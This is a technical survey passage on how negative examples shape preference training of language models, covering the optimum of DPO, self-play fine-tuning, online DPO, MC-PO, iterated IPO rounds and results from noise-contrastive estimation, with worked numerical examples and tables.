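A long response almost never appears twice in a dataset, so nearly every response is either always preferred or always rejected. Every pair then looks like a one-way edit, even if the distributions behind the data overlap completely. A fully flexible model would keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in every pair forever. Real training gives sensible results partly because it stops early and partly because the model can't treat each response separately. It has to rely on features such as length, tone or a particular claim, which recur in both preferred and rejected responses.

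The ratio $p/q$ is probably more useful when applied to such features. A feature that is twice as common in preferred responses as in negatives should become more common in the model's output, and one that is equally common in both should stay at roughly the same frequency. The runaway increase in headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since the preferred responses there always had more headings than the negatives.

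The formulas also assume that training finds the optimum. Kim, Bae and colleagues say that it often does not, because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. They constructed a family of losses that have the same optimum as DPO and differ only in how much weight each pair receives during training. If training reached that optimum, these losses would all produce the same model. But in dialogue tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, losses from this family produced better and more diverse responses than DPO.

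The independence assumption can also fail. When developers sample several responses and pair the best with the worst, selecting both from the same batch makes them dependent, so $p/q$ is at best an approximation. For labelled pairs, the doubtful assumption is Bradley–Terry. A group of people with different priorities can collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single set of scores fits such preferences, so the sampler influences the result under DPO as well, because it determines which comparisons count most in the fit.

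Every result in this section assumes that the negative distribution $q$ is fixed. If the negatives come from the model being trained, $q$ changes with each update, and so does the optimum.

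## Mathematical results: negatives drawn from the model being trained

Many pipelines sample negatives from the model being trained and resample them as it changes. The model may or may not converge under this procedure.

### Self-play fine-tuning

The simplest scheme of this kind keeps the preferred responses fixed and takes the negatives from the previous version of the model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) call it self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It needs a dataset of good responses but no judge. In each round, the current model answers the dataset's prompts. The next version then trains with the DPO loss on the dataset's responses paired with these answers as negatives, using the current model as the reference.

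In one of their examples, the question is how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The dataset's answer states that it has no current data but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The starting model gave exact but apparently invented percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. After one round of training, it gave a qualitative answer.

The previous version $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is both the reference and the source of negatives, so the optimum for independent negatives, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, becomes

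$$\pi_{\text{next}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{prev}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training raises the probability of responses that the model produces too rarely and lowers the probability of those it produces too often. Once the model matches the data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training no longer changes the model. Zixiang Chen and colleagues prove that the model is then at a minimum of the loss for every β, and that for at least one β, a model that differs from the data is not at a minimum.

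Suppose two responses appear in the data in proportions 0.8 and 0.2, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. With β = 2, the ratios $p/\pi_{\text{prev}}$ in the first round are 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each response's current probability by the square root of its ratio, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives 0.667 and 0.333. In the second round the ratios are 1.2 and 0.6, and the same calculation gives 0.739 and 0.261. The table shows the probability of the first response for this and other values of β.

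| β | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.999999 | less than 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Chen and colleagues infer from the update formula that the process converges to the data, and note that a larger β makes the steps smaller and more stable. But the process converges only if β is above ½. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that each round multiplies the gap $\log(p/\pi)$ by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from a constant. The gap halves each round when β = 2, but when β = 0.1 it grows ninefold and changes sign, so the model overshoots in one direction and then much further in the other.

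Real training doesn't swing like this, mainly because it stops long before reaching each round's optimum. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs (passes through the data) per round. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's negatives with the new ones, which probably reduces any overshoot.

Their results look like an approach to a fixed point. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been supervised fine-tuned on the dataset, and ran four rounds. The average score on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about one more over the last two combined, reaching 63.16. Longer training within the first round levelled off below the second round's score, so the fresh negatives did contribute something. Gains often shrink during training for other reasons, so this pattern is only weak evidence for the theory.

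Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed point also limits how good the model can become, because a model that matches the data perfectly can't improve on it. In their experiment, they trained on dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so their model could at best learn to write as those models do.

### Fresh negatives at every step

SPIN trains for a whole round against negatives from an old version of the model. Pan and colleagues analyse the case where the negatives always come from the current model, while the preferred responses and the reference model stay fixed. They prove that for small β, this form of online DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

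The DPO update for a pair raises the log-probability of $a$ and lowers that of $b$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(s(b) - s(a))$. If β is small, the scores are close to zero, so every pair has a weight of about β/2. The reductions then cancel on average, because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of all the others. A response that the model produces often is lowered often, but it also rises the most when other responses are lowered.

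If a model has a separate adjustable number for each response and gives one response a probability of 0.2, that response will be the negative in 20% of the samples drawn from the model. Each time, its number falls by 0.8 units. In the other 80% of samples, its number rises by 0.2 units. The average change is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so on average only the upward push on the preferred responses remains, which is supervised fine-tuning.

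The next term in the approximation pulls the model towards the reference, so Pan and colleagues arrive at roughly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(-\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

as the loss that training effectively minimises. The first term is the supervised loss. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

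The approximation is doubtful late in training. The log-probability of a long response can easily change by 50, which at β = 0.1 is a score of 5, and the weights are then far from equal. For a fully flexible model, though, the end point hardly depends on this. Setting $q = \pi$ in the formula for fixed negatives and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\,p(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

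In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the first response ends up with a probability of 0.78, close to its share of 0.8 in the data. With the same β, SPIN overshoots to 0.999999 in one round if that round is trained to its optimum. Most of the difference comes from how long the model trains before its negatives are replaced. The first step of every SPIN round is exactly a supervised step, because all scores start at zero, and the two methods diverge only as the negatives go out of date.

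Pan and colleagues compared online DPO with continued supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses, using two datasets and five benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, online DPO scored 19.0 against 18.7 with one dataset and 37.6 against 35.8 with the other. On the other four benchmarks, the differences were all below one point. Pan and colleagues call the results nearly identical, which is fair, but online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, and the theorem does not explain such a consistent lead.

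These results seem to conflict with those for SPIN, where Zixiang Chen and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning added less than one point. But their model had already trained on the same responses. Pan and colleagues chose prompts that their model had not seen during fine-tuning, so it may have had more to learn from supervised training.

### Negatives as samples for estimating a constant

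Both of these schemes use whatever the model writes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive a rule for choosing among several candidates by treating preference training as maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible.

Let μ be the distribution of the candidate pool. They model the preferred responses as

$$P_\theta(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{s(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \mu(y)\,e^{s(y)}$$

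where $s$ is the DPO score. Maximum likelihood then means minimising $-s(a) + \log Z$ for each preferred response $a$. The normalising constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible text, so it has to be estimated. Averaging $e^{s}$ over the preferred response and $M$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from the pool gives, apart from a constant, the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{s(y_i)}}$$

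This has the form of InfoNCE, and DPO is the case with one candidate. In this account, a negative represents all the texts that compete with $a$ for probability, and it doesn't have to be a bad response. A good set of negatives accurately estimates the effect of $Z$ on the gradient.

The gradient of $\log Z$ is the average gradient of the score under $P_\theta$, so the most useful samples are those likely under $P_\theta$. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, obtains approximate samples of this kind with little computation. It starts at a real data point, takes one or a few steps of a random process that would produce samples from the model if run long enough, and uses the resulting point as the sample.

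Zhuotong Chen and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called MC-PO. It draws $L$ candidates, adds the preferred response, and picks one of the $L + 1$ with probability proportional to $e^{s}$. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.5 and four candidates have the scores below.

| Response | Score | Probability of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
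| Candidate 2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Candidate 3 | −0.3 | 0.14 |
| Candidate 4 | −1.2 | 0.06 |

The algorithm favours hard negatives. Candidate 1, which the model barely distinguishes from the preferred response, is five times as likely to become the negative as candidate 4. If the algorithm picks the preferred response itself as the negative, the pair contains the same text twice and has no effect on training.

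*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, revised 2026) describes the method as a compromise between offline and online training. Other models can write the candidates in advance, and only the choice among them depends on the current model. The extra computation adds about 30% to the training time.

The weighting favors hard negatives only weakly at first. Before training, every score is zero, so the choice among candidates is uniformly random. The weight $e^{s}$ equals $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$, which depends on how much more likely a response has become, not on how likely it is. At β = 0.1, a candidate must become about a thousand times more likely for its weight to double.

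Zhuotong Chen and colleagues also give a more direct argument for hard negatives. The DPO update has the weight $\sigma(s(b) - s(a))$, so a negative with a higher score produces a larger update. But a larger update helps only if the negative is worse than the preferred response.

### What the statistical theory supports

*On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2024) links this kind of loss to contrastive divergence. Noise-contrastive estimation fits a model by training it to tell data from artificial "noise" samples. In the ranking version, as in the loss above, the model has to find the one real data point among several noise samples. The paper proves that this is the same as one step of contrastive divergence, provided that one averages over every possible pick, weighted by its probability. It also proves a similar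 result for Ceylan and Gutmann's method, in which the noise consists of altered copies of the data.

Olmin and colleagues therefore argue that the noise should resemble the current model. This differs from common advice in their field, which is to choose noise that resembles the data because that makes the task hard. If the noise is drawn from the model itself, the expected gradient with $J$ noise samples is $J/(J+1)$ times the exact maximum-likelihood gradient, so it points in the same direction. With one sample the factor is ½, and the ½ in Pan and colleagues' result has the same origin.

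They tested this by fitting a five-dimensional bell curve, repeating the experiment 20 times. Noise from the current model gave the best convergence. Noise from a learned approximation of the model also did much better than noise from the true data distribution, even though the approximation started out equal to that distribution.

Results about noise-contrastive estimation do not carry over directly to DPO. Noise-contrastive estimation corrects for the noise distribution, as Ceylan and Gutmann's loss does for the rule that edits data into negatives, so the choice of noise affects only how quickly and accurately the model learns. DPO has no such correction, so changing its negatives changes which model is optimal.

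### Where the selection rule leads

MC-PO changes the negatives in this way. It pairs each negative it picks with the preferred response and applies the ordinary logistic loss. The following calculation, which does not come from Zhuotong Chen and colleagues, shows what a fully flexible model would learn from this training.

With a very large pool, the picked negatives have the distribution $q(y) \propto \mu(y)\,e^{s(y)}$. The optimal score for negatives from $q$ is $\log(p/q)$, up to a constant. Substituting gives

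$$s(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{\mu(y)} - s(y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(y) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

The maximum-likelihood derivation was aiming for $\log(p/\mu)$, so the algorithm settles at half the intended score.

For example, suppose two responses make up 0.8 and 0.2 of the preferred responses and are equally common in the pool. The intended score difference is log 4, but training stops at half of that, log 2. At a difference of log 2, the first response has twice the weight of the second, so it makes up two thirds of the picked negatives. The first is then preferred over the second with probability 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.267, and the second over the first with probability 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.133. These odds are two to one, which matches the score difference of log 2.

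The algorithm as written has this fixed point for any pool size, as long as the candidates are independent draws from μ. The probability of a pair with $a$ preferred and $b$ picked is $p(a)\mu(b)e^{s(b)}$ times a factor that depends on the total weight of $a$, $b$ and the other candidates. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves that factor unchanged, so it cancels in the ratio. If an implementation left the preferred response out of the weights, the score would depend on the pool size. With a single candidate, which would always be picked, the score would reach the full $\log(p/\mu)$. As the pool grew, the score would approach half of that.

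This happens because the selection step favours high-scoring negatives and the weight in the logistic loss then favours them again. Using the selected negative without the second weight, as in contrastive divergence, would restore the intended score, and so would keeping all the candidates in the loss.

Halving the score has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so MC-PO keeps the model closer to the reference model but doesn't change which responses gain probability. MC-PO mostly beat DPO with randomly chosen negatives in benchmark tests, but if both use the same β, they differ in their optimum as well as in how informative their negatives are, which complicates the comparison.

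The exact factor of one half is unlikely to hold in those tests. They used the top-ranked response for each prompt as the preferred one and took the candidates from the responses ranked below it, so the two groups were not independent samples with a well-defined ratio.

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues also conclude from the theory that online methods work better than offline ones because their estimate of the gradient of $\log Z$ is unbiased (correct on average) if the preferred response comes from $P_\theta$. This explanation is unconvincing, because if the preferred responses were plain samples from $P_\theta$, the two parts of the gradient would cancel on average and the model would learn nothing. Their online variant learns because a judge selects the best of several samples.

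### When the model writes both responses

SPIN and Pan and colleagues' version of online DPO both have a fixed set of preferred responses to settle on. In much online training the model writes both responses and a judge picks the better one, so that anchor is missing. Yurong Chen and colleagues, who also showed how a fixed sampler affects IPO, studied what happens over many such rounds. They consider two settings. The first, λ, is the share of sampled responses that come from the current model, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, α, controls how closely the reference model follows the current one:

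$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 each new model becomes the next reference.

Take again the three responses with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. The best one beats the middle one only 73% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, with β = 0.1 and all samples from the current model, IPO gives the best response the following probabilities:

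| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Replaced each round (α = 1) | 0.87 | 0.987 | 0.999 |

The model ends up giving one answer almost every time, even though more than a quarter of the judgements between the top two answers favour the other one. Yurong Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse always happens with α = 1 if the judge is strongly transitive and no two neighbouring responses in the ranking perform identically against every opponent. With α below 1, the model keeps some variety, but the probability of the best response can still be close to 1 when $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ is large.

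They find the same behaviour for DPO. With Bradley–Terry labels, this follows from the standard optimum, because each round multiplies the model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. $T$ rounds, each with a new reference, therefore give the same result as one round with β divided by $T$. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 can move the model as far as one round at β = 0.01.

If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the model may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + m. Equal probabilities are then a natural resting point, but Yurong Chen and colleagues prove that the model moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

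$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also prove that the model converges to a single end point from any start, for any judge, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \big\rVert < 1$$

Here $P$ is the table of win probabilities, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector after we subtract ½ from every entry. For the three-way cycle, this factor is $m\sqrt{3}$.

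With a fixed reference, β = 0.1 and each response in the cycle beating the next 70% of the time ($m$ = 0.2), the model oscillates if more than about 87% of the samples come from the current model. Below about 58%, it is certain to converge. Between those values, equal probabilities are stable against small disturbances, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting point. Mixing in responses from a fixed source, keeping the original reference and raising β all help prevent both oscillation and collapse, but they also make the model change more slowly.

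Yurong Chen and colleagues checked these patterns in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. They built tables of win probabilities for groups of four responses, comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and correctness for another. This method can create cycles that no single rater would produce. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. Over 3,000 rounds, raising α or λ/β made the swings larger on average in the tables with cycles and the collapse more complete in the strongly transitive ones. The simulations updated four probabilities directly instead of training a language model, so they confirm the formulas but can't show how quickly a real chatbot would lose variety.

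## Statistical results and simulations: how informative and how varied negatives should be

Two ways of making negatives can have the same optimum but differ greatly in how many pairs a model needs to get close to it. For example, symmetric editing rules all have the same optimum, whether they change one word or twenty. Similarly, with labelled pairs, the DPO optimum doesn't depend on where the responses come from.

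Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B three times out of four, so the correct score difference is log 3, or about 1.10. After $n$ comparisons between them, the typical error of the estimated difference is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}}, \qquad P = 0.75$$

If 10% of the pairs in a dataset of 100,000 compare A with B, there are 10,000 comparisons and the typical error is 0.023. If 0.01% do, there are 10 comparisons and the typical error is 0.73. At β = 0.1, the error in the model's log-odds is ten times as large, so the odds of A against B would typically be off by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and about 1,500 in the second.

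### Noise-contrastive estimation

Much of the theory about efficient negatives comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced in *Noise-contrastive estimation*. It fits models whose probabilities have an unknown total by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise, which comes from a known distribution $q$. With equal amounts of data and noise, the ideal classifier gives a point $u$ the probability

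$$\frac{p(u)}{p(u) + q(u)}$$

of being real. Since $q$ is known, this also reveals $p$. If the noise has density 0.2 at some point and the ideal classifier is 75% sure that the point is real, then the data must have density 0.6 there. The method builds the classifier out of the model itself and treats the missing total as one more number to learn.

Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), considers which noise to use. With enough samples, almost any noise gives the right answer as long as it can appear wherever data can, but the choice affects the error at a given sample size. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise whose probability density has a known formula, that is easy to sample, and that resembles the data in some respect, such as how its dimensions vary together. They also recommend using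 as much noise as the computer can handle.

They reason that very different noise makes the classification too easy, so the model can succeed without learning much about the data's structure. They call this intuition only partly justified. The theorem behind it covers noise with exactly the same distribution as the data. For a model whose probabilities already sum to 1, the variance of the estimate is then $1 + 1/\nu$ times the lowest achievable, where ν is the number of noise samples per data point. This is twice the minimum for ν = 1 and 1.1 times for ν = 10. The choice of noise matters less as ν grows.

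This advice doesn't apply to DPO with independently drawn negatives, because DPO doesn't correct for $q$ and would leave the model unchanged if the negatives had the same distribution as the preferred responses.

### What makes a pair informative

Suppose the score of a response is a weight times some feature, such as the number of correct facts it contains, and training has to estimate the weight. Let Δ be the difference in the feature between the two responses and $d$ the resulting difference in score. In the standard theory of logistic regression, the information that one pair provides about the weight is

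$$\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\,\Delta^2$$

The variance of the estimate is 1 divided by the total information from all pairs. The product $\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)$ is largest when both responses are equally likely to win, while Δ² grows as the responses differ more. These conditions conflict, as the following values for a weight of 1 show.

| Difference Δ | Chance that the better response wins | Information from one pair |
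|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 |

Pairs are most informative when the better response wins about eleven times out of twelve. Near-copies provide little information because there is hardly any difference to learn from, and absurd negatives provide little because the better response is certain to win.

The idea that a negative should be a near miss goes back to Patrick Winston's work on concept learning in 1970, according to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025). The paper also reports that during one critical phase of training, an additional negative can improve a model's accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive example. That result is about adding more negatives, so it does not by itself show how close they should be.

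### Informative and varied are separate requirements

A common rule of thumb is that negatives should be informative and high in variance. This means that each pair should be informative, as described above, and that the pairs together should differ in all the ways the model needs to learn about. The rule seems to have no single source in the statistical literature.

With several features, Δ becomes a list of differences, and the information becomes a matrix:

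$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\,\Delta\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}$$

A simple example has 8,000 pairs and two features, completeness and accuracy, whose true weights are small enough that every comparison is nearly even. If half the negatives are less complete by one unit and the other half are less accurate by one unit, the typical error for each weight is about 0.03. If every negative is both less complete and less accurate by one unit, the typical error for the sum of the two weights is only about 0.02, but the data can't determine how much of the sum belongs to each feature. A model trained on these pairs might write long, inaccurate answers and still fit the training data as well as possible. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's proof that their estimates converge to the right answer rules out this situation by assuming that a similar matrix has full rank, which means that the data provide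 some information about every combination of parameters.

The word "variance" can refer to three different things here:

- **The spread of the negatives** is how widely they differ from the preferred responses and from one another. More spread helps if it covers features that the model has to learn.
- **The spread of their scores** is how much the negatives differ in quality. Ten rewordings of a correct answer can look very different and have almost the same score, while changing one digit in a calculation can lower the score sharply. A wide spread of scores offers more gaps to choose from, but the widest gap is not the most informative one.
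- **The variance of the estimate** is how much the trained model would change if the developers collected a new dataset of the same size and trained again. Lower is better.

A wider spread of negatives often reduces the variance of the estimate, so "high variance" can be good advice about the negatives but bad advice about the estimate.

### How large a perturbation should be

The trade-off between similar and dissimilar negatives is easiest to study when one number controls how similar they are to the data. Ceylan and Gutmann scaled the data so that each dimension had a standard deviation of 1, then made each negative by adding Gaussian noise of size ε to a data point. The noise is symmetric, so the correction term drops out and the loss is twice the logistic loss that DPO uses.

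At ε = 0, the negative is identical to the data point, so the loss is 2 log 2 (about 1.39) whatever the model's parameters are, and training cannot reduce it. When ε is too large, the negatives are so easy to recognise that the gradients become weak again. Ceylan and Gutmann therefore start with a small ε and increase it until the loss is clearly different from 2 log 2. For a neural network trained on small patches of wildlife photographs, they used ε = 0.75.

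The information formula shows how much a poor choice of ε can cost. The table below applies it to data from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, with one negative per data point. It compares the variance of the estimated mean with that of the ordinary average, which is the best available estimate. (This calculation does not come from Ceylan and Gutmann.)

| Perturbation size ε | Variance relative to the ordinary average |
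|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 82 |

Perturbations ten times too small are much worse here than perturbations ten times too large. But this depends on the data being one-dimensional, where even a large perturbation sometimes lands near the data by chance. In five dimensions, making a large ε ten times larger makes this about 100,000 times rarer.

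Ceylan and Gutmann compared their perturbed negatives with ordinary noise-contrastive estimation on three kinds of data. The benefit was clearest for data lying close to the five-dimensional equivalent of a ring, where they estimated how tightly the points cluster around it. The independent noise came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data, so it resembled the data in the way that Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend, but most of it fell in the empty middle of the ring, where it was easy to tell from the data. The perturbed points stayed close to the ring, and with ten negatives per data point, the estimation error was about a tenth of the error with independent noise.

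On data from a five-dimensional normal distribution, independent noise gave lower error than perturbing the data, because the noise already covered the data well. On the signal-separation model, the two methods were about equal once there was enough data. In both cases, the difference shrank as the number of negatives per data point grew. Perturbing the data is therefore most useful when realistic examples occupy a small, oddly shaped part of the space and we have no good way to sample from that part directly.

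### Why very small perturbations fail

Ceylan and Gutmann also argue that the loss remains meaningful as ε shrinks, even though its gradients become small. They prove that

$$\text{loss} = 2\log 2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,(\text{score-matching loss}) + \text{smaller terms}$$

Score matching (Hyvärinen, 2005) fits the slope of the log-density, meaning how quickly the log-probability rises or falls as one moves away from a point. The slope doesn't depend on the unknown normalizing total, so the method never has to compute that total. Score matching is connected to comparing two very close points because such a comparison also measures the slope between them.

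The equation holds on average over infinitely many perturbations. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Ryu, Shah and Wornell, 2025) shows that a finite number adds another term, which is proportional to ε, while the useful term is proportional to ε². The added term depends on the average direction of the perturbations, which is zero in theory but never exactly zero in a sample. With 10,000 perturbations in one dimension, the average is typically off by about 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the added term is about as large as the useful one, and at ε = 0.001 it is ten times larger, so the model ends up fitting the average direction that the sampled perturbations happen to have.

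The variance of the estimate therefore grows as 1/ε² when the number of negatives is fixed, as in the top rows of the table. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the connection to score matching is a misleading justification for very small perturbations. Their argument is consistent with Ceylan and Gutmann's theorem, since more negatives per data point bring the average direction closer to zero. But dividing ε by ten requires a hundred times as many negatives to keep the accidental term from growing.

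They illustrated this with 10,000 points from a bell curve with a mean of 1, varying ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 and the number of negatives per point from 1 to 64. They report that the loss located the mean fairly closely when ε was at least 0.01, or when ε was small and there were many negatives. "Fairly closely" seems generous for the smallest numbers of negatives. By the calculation above, the typical error at ε = 0.01 is about 2, or twice the mean, with one negative per point and about 0.25 with 64.

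Ryu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much data the method needs for a broad family of models. The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix much like the one above, built from the differences between data points and their negatives. This eigenvalue measures the information in the direction where the negatives vary least. The bound therefore supports the requirement for variety, since a large spread in one direction can't make up for almost none in another.

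Ryu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distant noise can also make the loss in noise-contrastive estimation arbitrarily flat, even when the only unknown is the mean of a normal distribution. Gradient descent then makes hardly any progress, however much data there is.

### The best noise is not the data distribution

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's advice led many researchers to assume that the ideal noise has the same distribution as the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) tested this in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*. They fixed the total number of data and noise samples and looked for the noise that gives the lowest estimation error.

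They first restricted the noise to bell curves and used equal amounts of data and noise. For estimating the variance of a bell curve, the best noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data, which made it about twice as wide. A wider spread of negatives was therefore better in this case. For estimating the mean, the best noise was shifted to one side of the data, and either side worked equally well. For estimating the correlation between two variables with a very slight positive correlation, the best noise had a negative correlation.

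Chehab and colleagues then let the noise take any shape. They proved that when noise samples vastly outnumber data points, or when the noise is already almost identical to the data, the best noise satisfies

$$q(u) \propto p(u)\,\lVert g(u) \rVert$$

where $g(u)$ measures how much the log-probability of $u$ changes when the parameters change, and the double bars denote its size on a suitable scale. The best noise therefore concentrates on points that are both realistic and sensitive to the parameters. For the variance of a bell curve, a point exactly one standard deviation from the mean has a sensitivity of zero, because widening the curve slightly doesn't change the probability there. The best noise avoids such points and favours the centre and the tails.

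The gains are moderate. The formulas imply that when noise samples vastly outnumber data points, using this noise instead of the data distribution removes 36% of the error above the theoretical minimum for the mean of a bell curve, and 53% for its variance. When data points vastly outnumber noise samples, Chehab and colleagues conjecture that all the noise should be concentrated on a few points. For the mean, these points are √2 standard deviations from the centre.

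They also found that the best share of noise is usually below half, although it is exactly half when the noise has the same distribution as the data. All of their examples have a single unknown parameter. They acknowledge that the ideal noise is hard to use in practice because computing it requires knowing the data distribution one is trying to learn.

This result can be reconciled with Olmin and colleagues' recommendation to use noise from the current model, because they studied whether each training step moves in the right direction, while Chehab and colleagues studied the error of the final estimate. Noise from the model can be a good choice early in training, when the model is far from the data, and slightly inefficient at the end.

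### Negatives drawn from the model

Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, studied hard negatives in a task where the model has to choose the correct label from a very large set. The exact loss, called cross-entropy, compares the correct label with every other one, which is expensive. A common shortcut compares it with a few sampled negatives. Zhang and Stratos treat the gradient of the shortcut as an approximation to the exact gradient, and prove that the difference between the two, for one input $x$, is

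$$\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial s_\theta(x, y)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for label $y$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ when it scores all labels. $\gamma_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is among the sampled candidates and the model then picks it. If the two probabilities are equal for every label, using only sampled candidates introduces no bias. Sampling negatives from the model brings the probabilities closer, because labels with high probability under the model then appear more often as candidates.

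Zhang and Stratos prove that with negatives drawn independently from the model, the bias disappears once the model matches the data. Because the true distribution minimises both losses, the bias also disappears at that point with uniformly random negatives, which they present as a contrast. The two kinds of negative differ in how training proceeds before that point.

A synthetic test with 1,000 labels and 4 negatives per example shows this difference. With random negatives, the sampled loss quickly fell to almost zero, since four random labels rarely include a plausible alternative to the correct one, but the gradient remained biased throughout. With hard negatives, the sampled loss stayed close to the exact loss, and the bias shrank as the model improved.

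They then tested entity linking, a real task in which a model reads a phrase in context and finds the encyclopedia entry it refers to. The dataset covers fictional worlds such as *Star Wars*, each with tens of thousands of entries, and the test uses worlds the model did not see in training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct entry was among the model's top 64, for a simple model and for their strongest one.

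| Negatives | Simple model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.80 | 87.62 |
| Half random, half hard | 84.16 | 89.62 |
| Hard | 84.87 | 88.68 |

Hard negatives helped both models, and the strongest model did best with a mixture. On a second dataset, based on news articles and Wikipedia, replacing half of the random negatives with hard ones raised accuracy from 82.40% to 88.01%.

In one example, the word "destruction" in a passage referred to the sacking of a city. The model trained on random negatives returned entries about people, places and devices whose names appeared in the passage, while the one trained with hard negatives returned entries about battles and disasters, including the right one. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching names is enough to tell the right entry from random negatives, but not from hard ones, which often contain the same names.

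Lower bias may not be the main reason for the improvement. When Zhang and Stratos tried a loss that adjusts the scores to correct the bias, the simple model scored 83.08, below the 84.87 it reached with plain hard negatives. They mention another explanation from Xiong and colleagues, that hard negatives produce larger gradients, which lowers the variance of the gradient estimate and speeds up training. MC-PO, which favours high-scoring negatives in preference training, is based on similar reasoning.

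### What carries over to text

The most general lesson is that the two responses in a pair should differ enough for the model to learn from the comparison, but not so much that it's obvious which is better. This applies most directly to labelled pairs under DPO, where a developer can choose pairs purely for how informative they are. With constructed pairs, making the negatives more informative usually changes the target as well. The information formula also assumes that either response could have been the preferred one, so it doesn't apply to one-way edits such as truncation.

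Text resembles the ring more than the bell curve. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and almost none of them are readable. Negatives made of random tokens would be like noise in the empty middle of the ring. Edited copies and samples from a language model both stay closer to real text, although editing is less reliable. Feng and colleagues list as a limitation that synthetic negatives are very noisy unless a model writes them token by token.

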